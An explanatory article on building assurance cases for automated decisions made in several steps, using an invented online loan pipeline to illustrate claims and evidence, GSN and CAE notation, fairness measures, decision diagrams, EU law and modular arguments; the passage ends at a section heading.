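# Assurance cases for automated decisions made in several steps

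## Automated decisions with several steps, and what an assurance case says about them

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. Engineers developed the method for nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways, where the property was safety. Developers and regulators now also apply it to software that helps decide who gets a loan or a job interview, where the property may be reliability or fairness. Models, fixed rules and people usually each settle part of such a decision, and a mistake in one part can pass through the others to the final outcome. In business lending, for instance, banks let AI tools score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026).

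### A loan pipeline

For example, an online lender might process personal loan applications in five steps. After an applicant uploads payslips and bank statements, a model called the document reader extracts the applicant's income. The fraud check flags suspicious applications. A second model produces the risk score, an estimate of how likely the applicant is to default given their income and credit history. The decision rule then approves applications with low risk and no flag, refuses those with high risk, and refers the rest to human review, where a member of staff approves or refuses each one.

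Each of these steps is a sub-decision with its own inputs and output, made by a model, a rule or a person. Sub-decisions form a pipeline when the output of one is an input of another. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) gives hiring as the simplest example, since a company first chooses whom to interview and then hires only from those people. Mortgages are more complicated, because a US lender looks at the applicant's credit score, which depends on earlier lending decisions, and those decisions depended on the applicant's credit score at the time.

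Suppose the document reader misses a digit and records a monthly income of £3,200 as £320. The risk score is high, which is correct for an income of £320, and the decision rule refuses the application because of that score, as intended. No human reviewer sees the application. A creditworthy applicant is refused a loan even though two of the three steps involved worked as designed.

The human steps need the same scrutiny as the models. In *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026) adapted a technique from safety engineering to the recruitment processes of a machinery company and a public university. With help from staff, they mapped the people, activities and flows of information, then asked at each point how unfair treatment could arise and where it could spread. They found that it could arise in up to 27% of the elements in a process, but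 did not measure how often it did. This is still a reason to require evidence for the human review, as for any other component, rather than assume it will catch failures in the other four.

### Claim, argument and evidence

The lender wants to show that its pipeline refuses few creditworthy applicants. Nobody could check that statement, because "few" and "creditworthy" are undefined. A usable version might be that, for personal loans under £10,000, the pipeline refuses at most 5% of applicants who would repay in full. (The numbers here and below are invented.) This version is a claim, a statement about the system that is either true or false.

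The argument explains why someone should believe the claim, usually by dividing it into subclaims. In this pipeline a refusal can happen in two places, so the lender might put forward two subclaims:

- The decision rule refuses at most 3% of creditworthy applicants outright.
- The human review refuses at most a further 2% of creditworthy applicants.

Both percentages are shares of all creditworthy applicants, so they can be added to give 5%. A manager of the human review would more naturally report that staff refuse 10% of the creditworthy applicants they see, but that figure can't be added until someone finds out what share of all creditworthy applicants is referred to them. If the decision rule refers 20% of creditworthy applicants, the human review refuses 10% of 20%, which is 2%, and the argument works. If an update makes the fraud check flag more applicants and the referred share rises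 to 40%, the human review refuses 4% and the total can reach 7%, even though staff still refuse 10% of the creditworthy applicants they see.

The argument also depends on there being no third route to a refusal. For example, the document reader might fail to read a blurred scan, and the application might then lapse after thirty days. That applicant has no loan, but neither subclaim includes the case. The condition that no third route exists is a side-claim, which is a condition that a step of the argument depends on. Adler and Klaes (2022) wrote in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* that, in every reasoning step, the higher claim holds if the subclaims and the related assumptions hold.

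The lowest subclaims rest on evidence, such as test results, logs and staff training records. For the decision rule, the lender might rerun several thousand past applications and count the refusals among people who repaid. But the lender knows who repaid only among the people it lent to, and this claim depends on whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Better evidence would come from a trial in which the lender approved a random sample of applicants it would otherwise have refused and recorded how many repaid.

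The rerun of past applications is good data, but the link between the data and the subclaim is weak. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) calls this link the warrant, a term from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, and illustrates it with fairness. A team claims that a model's outputs are fair because the team trained it under a fairness constraint, and offers the training results as evidence. The team doesn't say whether the constraint was a reliable and appropriate way to get fair outputs, and the claim should be accepted only if it was.

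Even a careful assurance case does not prove its claim. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, called such arguments inductive, meaning that the premises strongly support the conclusion without guaranteeing it, and noted that there is no generally accepted way to measure how strong the support is. An assessor ends up with a degree of confidence, which is the probability he or she assigns to the claim being true.

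### Two notations: GSN and CAE

Long arguments are hard to review as prose, so practitioners draw them as diagrams. Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s. A rectangle holds a goal, GSN's term for a claim. A parallelogram holds a strategy, a short description of how the lower goals support the one above, and a circle holds a solution, a reference to an item of evidence. Other shapes hold context, assumptions and justifications. The arrows connecting the shapes may not form a loop, so no goal can support itself. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) sets out the rules and warns that using GSN does not establish that an argument is true.

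Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), the notation of the British consultancy Adelard, has one kind of node for each word in its name. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* allows an author to omit the argument node where readers will see at once how the claim is supported. The CAE and GSN notations differ mainly in their shapes and the direction of their arrows. Rushby saw a larger difference in how people use them, with CAE users tending to explain at length why a step is justified and GSN users relying more on the diagram to convey the argument.

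| Part of the loan case | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|
| The pipeline refuses at most 5% of creditworthy applicants | Goal | Claim |
| Argue over the two places where a refusal can happen | Strategy | Argument |
| Report on the trial with randomly approved applicants | Solution | Evidence |
| No application ends without a loan by any other route | Assumption | Side condition of the argument |

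Entering the side-claim as an assumption in GSN means that the author deliberately leaves it unsupported. A lender with logs of how every application ended would do better to write the side-claim as a goal and attach the logs to it. Rushby complained that neither notation defines exactly what an assumption means, and considered this an obstacle to trusting cases written in them.

### From reactor safety to fairness

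The UK nuclear industry took up safety cases after the Windscale fire of 1957, and legislation in 1965 made them compulsory. The regulator set the goal, and the operator, who knew the plant best, had to show how it met that goal. Other industries followed after disasters. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists the King's Cross and Clapham accidents on the railways and the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. The UK's Defence Standard 00-56 supplied a definition of a safety case that writers still cite. It ties the case to a particular use of the system in a particular environment, so a case that a vehicle is safe enough on a test range does not cover the same vehicle on a public road.

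Early safety cases were narratives about a design. In the late 1970s, British engineers were considering an American reactor whose shutdown system relied on computers, and they had no good way to include computers in such a narrative, so they required an explicit argument from the evidence to the safety goals. But as late as 1995, according to Rushby, three specialists who studied industrial safety cases reported that they always had to annotate the text to extract the argument.

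Safety cases have spread widely, but it is less clear how well they work. Rushby wrote that reportable accidents in the UK offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade of the reform that followed Piper Alpha. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of safety cases from that of other changes in those years. Habli and colleagues, who favour the method, acknowledged the critics' point that robust evidence of its effectiveness is lacking. They also acknowledged that a safety case can become mere paperwork, a danger that a review highlighted after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006.

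The method is not limited to safety. Engineers soon wrote assurance cases for security and general dependability, and later ones addressed ethical goals. The *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) defines assurance cases broadly enough to cover claims about any property of an AI system. *Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) applies the approach to the fairness of a tool that helps clinicians predict which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recommends assurance cases as a way to organise explanations of AI decisions, in guidance that is under review following a change in the law. One fairness claim in the ICO's *Annexe 5* is that the outcome a model learns to predict does not itself reflect structural bias or discrimination. For the lender,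 that would mean asking whether past defaults resulted partly from the worse terms that some groups had to accept.

### Reliability, group fairness and individual fairness

Reliability is the probability that a component or system gives a correct result on the inputs it meets in use. If the document reader gets the income right on 98 of every 100 applications that arrive, its reliability is 98%. This figure applies to that mix of applications. If the lender starts to attract self-employed applicants with irregular paperwork, the same software may be less reliable.

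Group fairness requires some statistic to be equal, or nearly equal, across groups such as men and women. The statistic may be the selection rate, which here is the share of all applicants who get a loan. It may instead be the share of qualified applicants who get one, and this requirement is called equal opportunity. A pipeline can meet one requirement and fail the other. Suppose 70 of 100 applicants in one group and 50 of 100 in another are creditworthy, and the pipeline approves 90% of the creditworthy applicants in each group and nobody else. Equal opportunity holds, but the selection rates are 63% and 45%.

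A claim of fairness therefore has to specify which statistic it uses. Kaas and colleagues recalled the dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants in the United States will reoffend, in which the two sides relied on different statistics. Journalists at ProPublica called the tool discriminatory because it was more likely to wrongly label black defendants as high risk and white defendants as low risk. Its defenders answered that defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race.

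The lender's claim about refusals includes no group statistics, so it can hide large differences between groups. If one group makes up a tenth of creditworthy applicants, the pipeline could refuse 32% of that group and 2% of the rest, and the overall refusal rate would still be 5%.

Individual fairness concerns pairs of people. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) describes it as requiring that individuals who are similar with respect to a task have similar probabilities of each outcome. To apply this to loans, someone must first decide which applicants count as similar, which is the hard part in practice. The requirement is also strict. If a decision rule approves everyone below a certain risk score and refuses everyone above it, two applicants with scores just below and just above the cutoff have a 100% and a 0% chance of approval, and the rule fails the test unless there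 is a good reason to call them very different.

### When a property of the parts holds for the whole

Where it can, the lender should test the pipeline from end to end rather than argue from its parts. But repayment takes years to observe, and if a supplier replaces the document reader in the meantime, the results describe a pipeline that no longer exists. Different organisations may also run different steps, as Bower and colleagues pointed out. Each can usually vouch only for its own steps, which is one reason to divide an assurance case into modules.

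Let C1 to C5 be the five sub-decisions and S the pipeline they form. The question is whether S has property P whenever C1 to C5 all have it and, if not, what further condition Q would make the inference valid. Q might concern the inputs each part receives, how the parts connect, or whether they tend to fail on the same applications. In an assurance case, Q appears as a side-claim. A property carries over if the whole has it whenever the parts have it and the stated conditions hold. Letting Q be "S has P" would satisfy this definition trivially, so a useful Q has to be something an assessor can check without already knowing whether S has P.

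The parts often cannot have the same property as the whole. For example, the document reader does not decide whether to refuse applicants, so it has no refusal rate. The question is then which properties of the parts, together with which Q, are enough for the property the lender cares about.

Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a release of data can reveal about any one person, still holds when releases are combined, but the guarantee is weaker. NIST, the US standards institute, explains that two releases with privacy losses of at most ε₁ and ε₂ have a total loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂. Individual fairness does not carry over in general, since Dwork and Ilvento proved that classifiers that are each fair in isolation can form an unfair system. They also showed that components that look unfair can form a fair system if combined carefully, so one component failing a fairness test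 does not prove that the whole system is unfair.

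## Drawing the decision as a network of sub-decisions

The way sub-decisions connect determines whether a property they have also holds for the whole decision, so the lender has to map the connections before dividing its argument. A decision network is a directed graph that shows the sub-decisions, the information each one uses and how they lead to the final outcome. Decision analysts draw these graphs to find the best choice under uncertainty, and business analysts use them to specify the logic that software or staff should follow.

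### Influence diagrams

Decision analysts draw this network as an influence diagram. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date its invention to the mid-1970s and recall that it replaced awkward work with decision trees. A tree needs a separate branch for every sequence of choices and events, whereas an influence diagram has one node for each variable.

*Two Procedures for Compiling Influence Diagrams* (2013), which also calls these diagrams "decision networks", uses circles for chance nodes, rectangles for decision nodes and diamonds for value nodes, or utility nodes. A chance node is something the decision maker does not control, such as whether an applicant would repay. It has a probability for each of its values, given the nodes that have arrows into it. A decision node is a choice, and a value node assigns a number to each combination of choices and events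 that matters to the decision maker.

An arrow into a decision node, called an information arc, means that the decision maker will know the value at the start of the arrow before choosing. The decision maker does not have to use that value, according to *Information/Relevance Influence Diagrams* (2013). For example, a reviewer may have the payslips on screen and never open them.

To compute the expected utility of a choice, the analyst multiplies the utility of each possible state by its probability and adds up the results:

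EU(d | e) = Σₛ P(s | e, d) × U(s, d)

Here d is the choice, e is the information available and s runs over the states that affect the utility. For each e, the best rule picks the d with the highest expected utility.

Suppose that 90% of the lender's applicants would repay, that a repaid loan earns £300, that a default loses £2,000 and that a refusal earns nothing. With no further information, approving an applicant is worth 0.9 × £300 − 0.1 × £2,000 = £70 on average, so the lender should approve everyone.

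The lender can add a risk score to the diagram, with an information arc from the score to the decision. The score comes out high for 20% of the people who would repay and 70% of those who would default. A quarter of applicants get a high score, and 72% of that quarter would repay. Approving one of them is worth 0.72 × £300 − 0.28 × £2,000 = −£344, so the lender should refuse them. Among applicants with a low score, 96% would repay, and approving one is worth £208. Averaged over all applicants, the new rule earns 0.75 × £208 = £156, which is £86 more per application than deciding without the score. This £86 is the value of the information arc. Shachter interprets such a difference in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* as the most that the decision maker should pay for the information.

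The rule that maximises profit also refuses 20% of the applicants who would have repaid, four times the 5% limit in the lender's claim. A policy is optimal only with respect to what the value node includes, so to meet the limit the lender has to add the losses of wrongly refused applicants to that node or impose the limit separately.

With several decisions, the analyst solves the last one first and works backwards. This normally requires the "no forgetting" assumption that every decision maker knows all the information available at earlier decisions. *Theory-Based Inductive Learning* (2013) notes that influence diagrams also assume a single decision maker. The loan pipeline breaks both assumptions, since a supplier may run the document reader and the reviewer may see the risk score without the payslips behind it.

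Analysts have remedies for both problems. *Solving Influence Diagrams using HUGIN, Shafer-Shenoy and Lazy Propagation* (2013) covers the limited-memory influence diagram, which drops the no-forgetting assumption, so the arrows into a decision node show exactly what is known at that point. Shachter draws somebody else's choice as a chance node. For example, a clinic deciding whether to offer a screening test has to treat the patient's later choice of treatment as uncertain.

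### Decision requirements diagrams

Decision Model and Notation (DMN) is a standard for business analysts. The Object Management Group (OMG), an industry consortium, adopted the first version in September 2015, and OMG's *Decision Model and Notation* (2024) describes version 1.5. According to OMG's *Model Your Decisions with DMN*, a decision requirements diagram shows which decisions a business makes and what each depends on, and decision tables or expressions specify the logic for each decision.

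FICO's *Book Excerpt* lists four main types of element in the diagram: decisions, input data, business knowledge models and knowledge sources. A business knowledge model is reusable logic, such as a scoring formula that several decisions call. A knowledge source is an authority for the logic, such as a credit policy or a statute. Coenen (2013), in *Introduction to OMG's new standard DMN 1.0*, described automation as optional, so a decision box can also represent a staff member's judgement.

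Three styles of arrow connect these elements. A solid arrow, called an information requirement, runs from an input or a decision to the decision that needs it. Solid arrows must not form a loop. A dashed arrow with an open head shows that a decision calls reusable logic, and a dashed arrow ending in a filled circle connects an authority to whatever it governs. OMG's *Decision services*, a draft revision of parts of the standard, states that a diagram with only decisions, input data and solid arrows is equivalent to a data-flow diagram.

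Lending is a common use. The Apache Software Foundation reproduces a loan-origination example from version 1.4 of the standard, with separate decisions for affordability, risk category and application routing.

### The loan pipeline in both forms

In an influence diagram of the loan pipeline, arrows run from the applicant's true income to the uploaded documents, and from the documents to the extracted income. Arrows also run from the extracted income and the credit history to the risk score. Information arcs run from the risk score and the fraud flag to the decision rule. Another arrow runs from true income to a node for whether the applicant would repay. That node and the final outcome together determine the lender's profit.

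In a decision requirements diagram, solid arrows run from the documents to the income decision, from that decision to the risk score, and from the score and the flag to the decision rule. A final box combines the results of the rule and the human review into a loan outcome.

| Part of the pipeline | Influence diagram | Decision requirements diagram |
|---|---|---|
| True income | Chance node | No symbol |
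| Whether the applicant would repay | Chance node | No symbol |
| Uploaded documents | Chance node | Input data |
| Extracted income, fraud flag, risk score | Chance nodes | Decisions |
| Decision rule | Decision node | Decision with a decision table |
| Human review | Chance node, as someone else's choice | Decision |
| Scoring formula | Probabilities inside a node | Business knowledge model |
| Credit policy | No symbol | Knowledge source |
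| Lender's profit | Value node | No symbol |

The requirements diagram contains only information that the lender holds. Its one box for income holds the figure the document reader produced, so a payslip misread as £320 looks the same as one read correctly. The lender's claim is about applicants who would repay, but the diagram has no variable for whether an applicant would repay. An assessor needs the influence diagram to see which facts about the world a claim depends on, and which of these nobody observes at the time of the decision.

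The requirements diagram is better than an influence diagram at recording where the logic came from. If the lender uses the same language model to read payslips and to summarise each file for the reviewers, the requirements diagram shows one business knowledge model with dashed arrows to both decisions. In an influence diagram the two steps would be separate chance nodes, and an analyst would have to think of adding a node for the errors they have in common.

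Neither diagram shows that most applications never reach human review. An arrow from the decision rule to the review means only that the reviewer has the rule's result. Shachter warns against reading influence diagrams as flow charts. The same applies to requirements diagrams, which OMG designed for use with a separate process notation.

### A formal definition of a pipeline

Bower and colleagues gave a definition that does include the routes out. A straight pipeline acts on a set O, such as all applicants, and has n stages. Each stage t has a decision function fₜ, which produces the stage's output. Each stage except the last also has a pass rule gₜ, which turns that output into 1 (continue) or 0 (stop). For an applicant x, the outputs are

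f̂₁(x) = f₁(x)

f̂ₜ(x) = fₜ(x, f̂ₖ(x), …, f̂ₜ₋₁(x)) for t = 2, …, n

where k sets how far back stage t can see and may differ from stage to stage. (The paper prints the last term as f̂ₜ, which must be a slip, since a stage cannot take its own output as an input.) The pipeline's result is f̂ₙ(x) if gₜ(f̂ₜ(x)) = 1 at every earlier stage, and FAIL otherwise.

In a filtering pipeline, such as hiring, every output is yes or no and only people with a yes continue. In a cumulative pipeline, a later stage can use earlier outputs, as when a parole board sees both the prisoner's risk score and the sentence. In an informed pipeline, a stage also has summary statistics about earlier outcomes, such as the proportion of women in the applicant pool. Bower and colleagues left these statistics implicit in the decision functions and acknowledged that their notation cannot describe linked decisions that react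 to statistics about each other. They used their definition of a pipeline to work out when a pipeline made of fair stages is itself fair.

The loan pipeline almost fits this structure. Its five steps are the stages, and the pass rule after the decision rule stops refused applications. The application with the blurred scan, which lapsed after thirty days, also ends in FAIL, so counting the creditworthy applicants who ended in FAIL would have included the route that the lender's two subclaims did not cover.

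Approved applications are harder to place, because they should skip the human review and the only early exit is FAIL. The lender can handle this by defining stage 5, the human review, to return "approve" at once if the decision rule approved, and to ask a member of staff only about referred applications. But then the statistics for stage 5 combine staff decisions with automatic approvals. If staff get 40 of 200 referred cases wrong, their error rate is 20%. If stage 5 also passes on 600 automatic approvals, all correct, its error rate is 5%. An assurance case that used the 5% as evidence about human review would greatly understate the staff's error rate.

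### What the map has to include

A claim about the whole decision can fail because a connection is missing from the network. Shachter gives the example of contract bidding, where every bid is an estimate of the same unknown value, so the winner is likely to be a company that estimated too high. For years the accepted model left out this connection and assumed that, once a company knew its own bid, its competitors' bids gave it no new information about what the contract was worth. Oil companies paid many extra millions of dollars for leases on the Gulf Coast before Capen, Clapp and Campbell published the correct model in 1971.

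Shared inputs cause similar trouble in a loan pipeline. Suppose the fraud check compares the applicant's income with their occupation, and the risk score uses the same extracted income figure. One misread payslip can then produce both a fraud flag and a high risk score, and a reviewer may take the two warnings for independent evidence. The same can happen when two steps share a model. Shachter describes a security system with an intrusion sensor and a motion sensor, either of which can raise the alarm if the other breaks. Both run on the same power supply, so a power failure disables them together.

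The map needs an arrow to the human review from everything the reviewer has on screen, including the risk score if the software displays it. These arrows don't show which information reviewers use, so the lender also needs logs of which documents they open. Reviewers who see the score first and rarely open the payslips provide little protection against a misread income.

Neither kind of diagram allows information to flow in a circle, so the nodes in a feedback loop need dates. Shachter draws a separate node for each period to show how prices and quantities affect each other. The lender can do the same for its own feedback loops. This year's refusals affect next year's credit histories, and this year's loans supply the repayment records for training the next risk score.

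Drawing the loop does not show how its effects will develop over time. Bower and colleagues discuss prize money for marathons in which women make up 10% of the elite runners. If organisers set each sex's prize money in proportion to the square root of its share of the runners, women get 25% of the money. Because this is more than their share of the field, more women enter the following year, and participation would typically settle at an even split. If the prize money is instead inversely proportional to the share, women get 90% of it, and participation tends to move away from an even split. An assessor who had seen only one year's race could not tell which way participation would go.

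The map should also show where people can withdraw. Bower and colleagues' pass rules depend only on a stage's output, so they don't cover an applicant who gets tired of waiting and leaves. Suppose the decision rule refers 200 creditworthy applicants to human review, and staff refuse 10% of those they assess. If everyone waits, staff refuse 20. If 40 withdraw during a long delay, staff refuse only 16 of the remaining 160, but 56 creditworthy people leave without a loan instead of 20. Whether the 40 count against the lender depends on the wording of the claim, and that question is easy to miss if the map doesn't show withdrawals.

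If software agents create new sub-decisions while they run, the lender cannot map the whole network in advance and has to record it as it forms.

### Where to cut

An analyst can draw the same pipeline with five boxes or fifty. The document reader, for example, could become two steps, one that finds the payslip and one that reads the income from it. Smaller boxes make it easier to trace a failure to its source, but every new box adds an interface that someone has to specify and check.

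Some evidence about this trade-off comes from a software engineering study in which dividing a task made faults traceable but did not get more of them fixed. In *AuditCoder*, Huang, Zhou and Lyu (2026) built a system in which language models write a program from a task graph. Before any code exists, a planner divides the task into units, each with a goal, an interface and its own checks. The system then records which unit each piece of code belongs to. To test whether these records help locate faults, they planted one fault in each of 100 working programs. The system selected a region to repair in 93 of them, and in 88 the region contained the faulty unit. It repaired 85 of the faults, while two rival systems without such records repaired 86 and 87.

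Huang and colleagues also compared two programming tasks, with ten attempts at each. All ten attempts succeeded on the first task, which divided into steps such as parsing the input and building an automaton (a simple state machine). The results of these steps had a clear meaning and could be tested separately. Only one attempt succeeded on the second task, in which limits on character frequencies, rules about symmetric pairs and a conservation rule together determined which answers were valid. Units that looked plausible on their own discarded information that other units needed. The researchers chose these tasks as illustrations, so the counts are not estimates of how often division works. For tasks like the second, they recommend using a coarser unit, revising the graph or not attempting a local repair.

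The same kind of failure can happen in lending. The document reader's output is a good place to divide the decision, because a clerk can compare the extracted income with the payslip without knowing anything about risk scores. But an affordability limit can depend on two models at once. Suppose an applicant can afford £300 a month, one model sets the amount of the loan and another sets the term. Ignoring interest, £6,000 over 24 months is affordable at £250 a month, and so is £3,000 over 12 months. But £6,000 over 12 months costs £500 a month. No test of either model alone can show that the limit holds. The lender should treat amount and term as a single sub-decision, or give one model the other's output and require it to keep repayments within the limit.

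Sometimes the lender cannot divide a part of the decision because another company owns it. OMG's draft revision allows an analyst to draw an outside service as a closed box if its publisher wants to protect a proprietary method. The arrows then end at the border of the box. A lender that buys risk scores from a credit bureau can test them against repayments, but it needs the bureau's cooperation to support any claim about how the bureau calculates them.

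### Where the law cuts

The EU's Court of Justice has had to decide which step counts as the decision when a credit bureau calculates a score and a bank acts on it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Case C-634/21 arose after a German applicant who had been refused a loan asked the credit bureau SCHUFA how it had calculated the applicant's score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

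The EU Court of Justice rejected this argument on 7 December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the third party that receives the score "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the bureau would have the information about the score but no duty to provide it, and the bank would generally not have that information.

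This test depends on how the parts are connected as well as on the part itself. The same score may be a decision when a bank refuses almost everyone below a cutoff, but only an input when a loan officer weighs it alongside a lot of other evidence. A bureau cannot tell which it is by examining its own software. In the loan pipeline, the decision rule refuses every high-risk application without human review, so a bureau supplying the score to such a lender in the EU would very probably be making an automated decision.

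The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, draws its lines around AI systems. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, among them assessing people's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision-making. The exemption covers a system that does one of the following:

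- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless there is proper human review;
- performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, whatever its task. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation or reliability.

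The risk score profiles applicants, so it does not qualify for the exemption. A separate document reader has a much stronger claim to it, since the Act's recitals give turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. A supplier that sold the reader and the score as one system would probably lose that claim, because the combined system profiles applicants. The exemption is not evidence that a component is reliable. In the misread payslip example, the document reader caused the wrongful refusal even though its task was narrow.

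Under the Act as adopted, a provider that relies on Article 6(3) must document its assessment before putting the system on the market, and must also register the system. The original text applied the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The date now in force is in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

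## Dividing the assurance case along the parts of the system

Once the lender has mapped its sub-decisions, it can divide its claim about refusals into smaller claims that different teams or suppliers can check. Each division is a step in the argument, and it can fail even when all the smaller claims are true.

### The five CAE building blocks

Authors who use CAE can build an argument from five standard kinds of step, called blocks. Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, derived them from the structure of real cases. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives a short definition of each, and the lender's case needs all five:

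- Concretion gives part of a claim a more precise definition, as when the lender replaced "few" with a 5% limit.
- Decomposition divides a claim into parts, here the 3% limit for the decision rule and the 2% limit for the human review.
- Calculation works out one value from others. The lender used it to convert its staff's refusal rate into a share of all creditworthy applicants.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to a test or record that directly supports it. Clerks compare the document reader's figures with the payslips in 2,000 applications and find 24 errors.
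- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something equivalent. The lender moves from those 2,000 applications to the ones it will receive next month.

Evidence incorporation and substitution are often used together. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) distinguishes the measured claim, which states what the evidence is, from the useful claim, which states what it means. Here the measured claim is that the clerks found 24 errors, which few people would dispute. The useful claim is that the reader misreads the income of at most 2% of creditworthy applicants. But the clerks' sample also included people who would default. If 90% of applicants are creditworthy and all 24 errors affected them, their error rate would be 24 in 1,800, or 1.3%, which is far enough below 2% to leave some room for sampling error. The useful claim also requires the sample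 to resemble next month's applications, which arithmetic cannot establish.

That resemblance is a side-claim, and nearly every block needs one. Bloomfield and Rushby want the subclaims and the side-claim together to logically guarantee the claim above them. If they don't, the author should mark the step as inductive and examine it especially carefully. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), for example, the evidence is a successful test of an emergency protocol for taking down dangerous systems, and the side-claim is that the test was representative of real conditions. Authors often leave side-claims out of an outline to keep it short, but *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* warns that a real case has to state and justify them.

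### The loan case down to its evidence

The 3% limit on outright refusals involves three components, because the decision rule acts on the risk score and the score uses the income from the document reader. The lender can divide the limit according to whether the reader got the income right, allowing 2% for refusals after a misreading and 1% for refusals after a correct reading. The side-claim that every reading is either right or wrong needs no evidence.

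The 2% limit then follows from the reader's error rate alone, so the lender does not need to know how misreadings affect the score. If the reader misreads the income of at most 2% of creditworthy applicants, the rule cannot refuse more than 2% of them after a misreading, even if it refuses everyone whose income was misread.

| Claim about creditworthy applicants | Components | Evidence | Side-claim |
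|---|---|---|---|
| The reader misreads at most 2% of incomes | Document reader | Clerks' check of 2,000 applications | The sample resembles current applications |
| Given the right income, the rule refuses at most 1% outright | Risk score, decision rule | Trial with randomly approved applicants, using monthly incomes typed in by clerks | The trial loans had the usual terms |
| The rule refers at most 20% to staff | Fraud check, risk score, decision rule | Referral logs from the trial | The fraud settings have not changed since |
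| Staff refuse at most 10% of those they see | Human review | Staff verdicts, recorded before the random approvals | Staff did not know which files were in the trial |
| No application ends without a loan by another route | All five | Logs of how each application ended | The logs are complete |

The total is 2% + 1% + (20% × 10%) = 5%, which leaves no margin. If a cheaper reader misread 3% of incomes, the lender would have to cut a percentage point elsewhere. It could do so by immediately approving half of the creditworthy applicants it now refers to staff, but it would have to identify them first.

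### A claim that is easy to forget

Suppose some applicants upload weekly payslips. The reader extracts £800, which matches the payslip, so the clerks count it as correct. The risk score did well in its trial because the clerks had typed in monthly incomes. But in the live pipeline, the score treats £800 as a month's income, and the rule refuses an applicant who earns about £3,500 a month. If 4% of creditworthy applicants upload weekly payslips and the rule refuses them all, total refusals could reach 9% even though every component passed its test.

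The table lacks a claim that the components interact only in the ways the argument assumes. *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (Kelly, 2001) includes such a claim in a worked example. The top goal is that a system is acceptably safe, and the argument covers its functions one by one. This argument holds only if the functions are independent, so Kelly made their independence a separate goal with its own supporting argument.

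The steps of a loan pipeline are not independent, because each uses the results of others. The lender needs a more specific claim that lists what passes between the components, in what units, and what happens when a value is missing. Kelly, writing about aircraft whose applications share computers, borrowed a distinction between intended and unintended interactions from a European railway standard. The risk score reaching the decision rule is an intended interaction. If the reader and the fraud check share a server, a rush of uploads could cause an unintended one by making the fraud check time out and flag everyone. According to the standard, unintended effects can also travel through intended connections, as with the weekly payslips.

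Kelly suggested different arguments for intended and unintended interactions. A general argument about the infrastructure can rule out many unintended interactions, whichever applications run on it. The lender might support such an argument by reserving computing capacity for each component. The intended interactions depend on the set of components, so the lender has to examine them again when it changes that set.

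### Modules and away goals

Kelly put the independence goal in a separate module, a part of the argument with its own goals, context and evidence. To use a goal from another module, an author draws an away goal, which repeats the goal's exact wording and names the module that supports it. The lender's main module could include the away goal "The document reader misreads the income of at most 2% of creditworthy applicants", while the clerks' check stays in the document reader's module. CAE has a similar element, the sub-case, which *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes as repeating a claim from another argument module.

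Anyone who uses an away goal is also claiming that the two modules have compatible contexts. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group gives the example of a goal that a property must hold seven days a week, supported by a module that covers only Monday to Friday. The support is invalid, however good the evidence for weekdays. The lender would make the same mistake if it used a reader for self-employed applicants when the supplier had tested it only on salaried employees' payslips.

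According to the working group, an author should check before joining two modules that their goals match, their contexts are consistent, every cited element exists, and the support is sufficient. If the goals don't match exactly, it recommends a separate contract module to argue that the support is still adequate. Two modules may support each other as long as the argument is not circular. Suppose the payslip reader's module assumes that payslips are genuine because the fraud check catches forgeries, while the fraud module assumes that incomes are accurate because the reader extracted them. Neither assumption then has independent support.

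How much a module should reveal is a matter of judgement. Kelly wanted every module to expose all its context and evidence, and blamed hidden assumptions for unsafe reuse of components, as in the Ariane 5 rocket. The current GSN standard allows a supplier to publish less to protect commercial secrets, as long as it includes all the context relevant to the goals it publishes. A lender may therefore learn under what conditions a reader is accurate without seeing the test results, and would need an auditor to inspect those results.

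When the case is divided into modules, a change need not reopen all of it. If a new version of the reader still meets the same goals in the same context, only the reader's module needs revision. If the new version also writes summaries for the reviewers, the lender has to revise the argument about interactions as well. Moving all the models onto one shared platform could affect almost every module.

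### Relying on suppliers' cases

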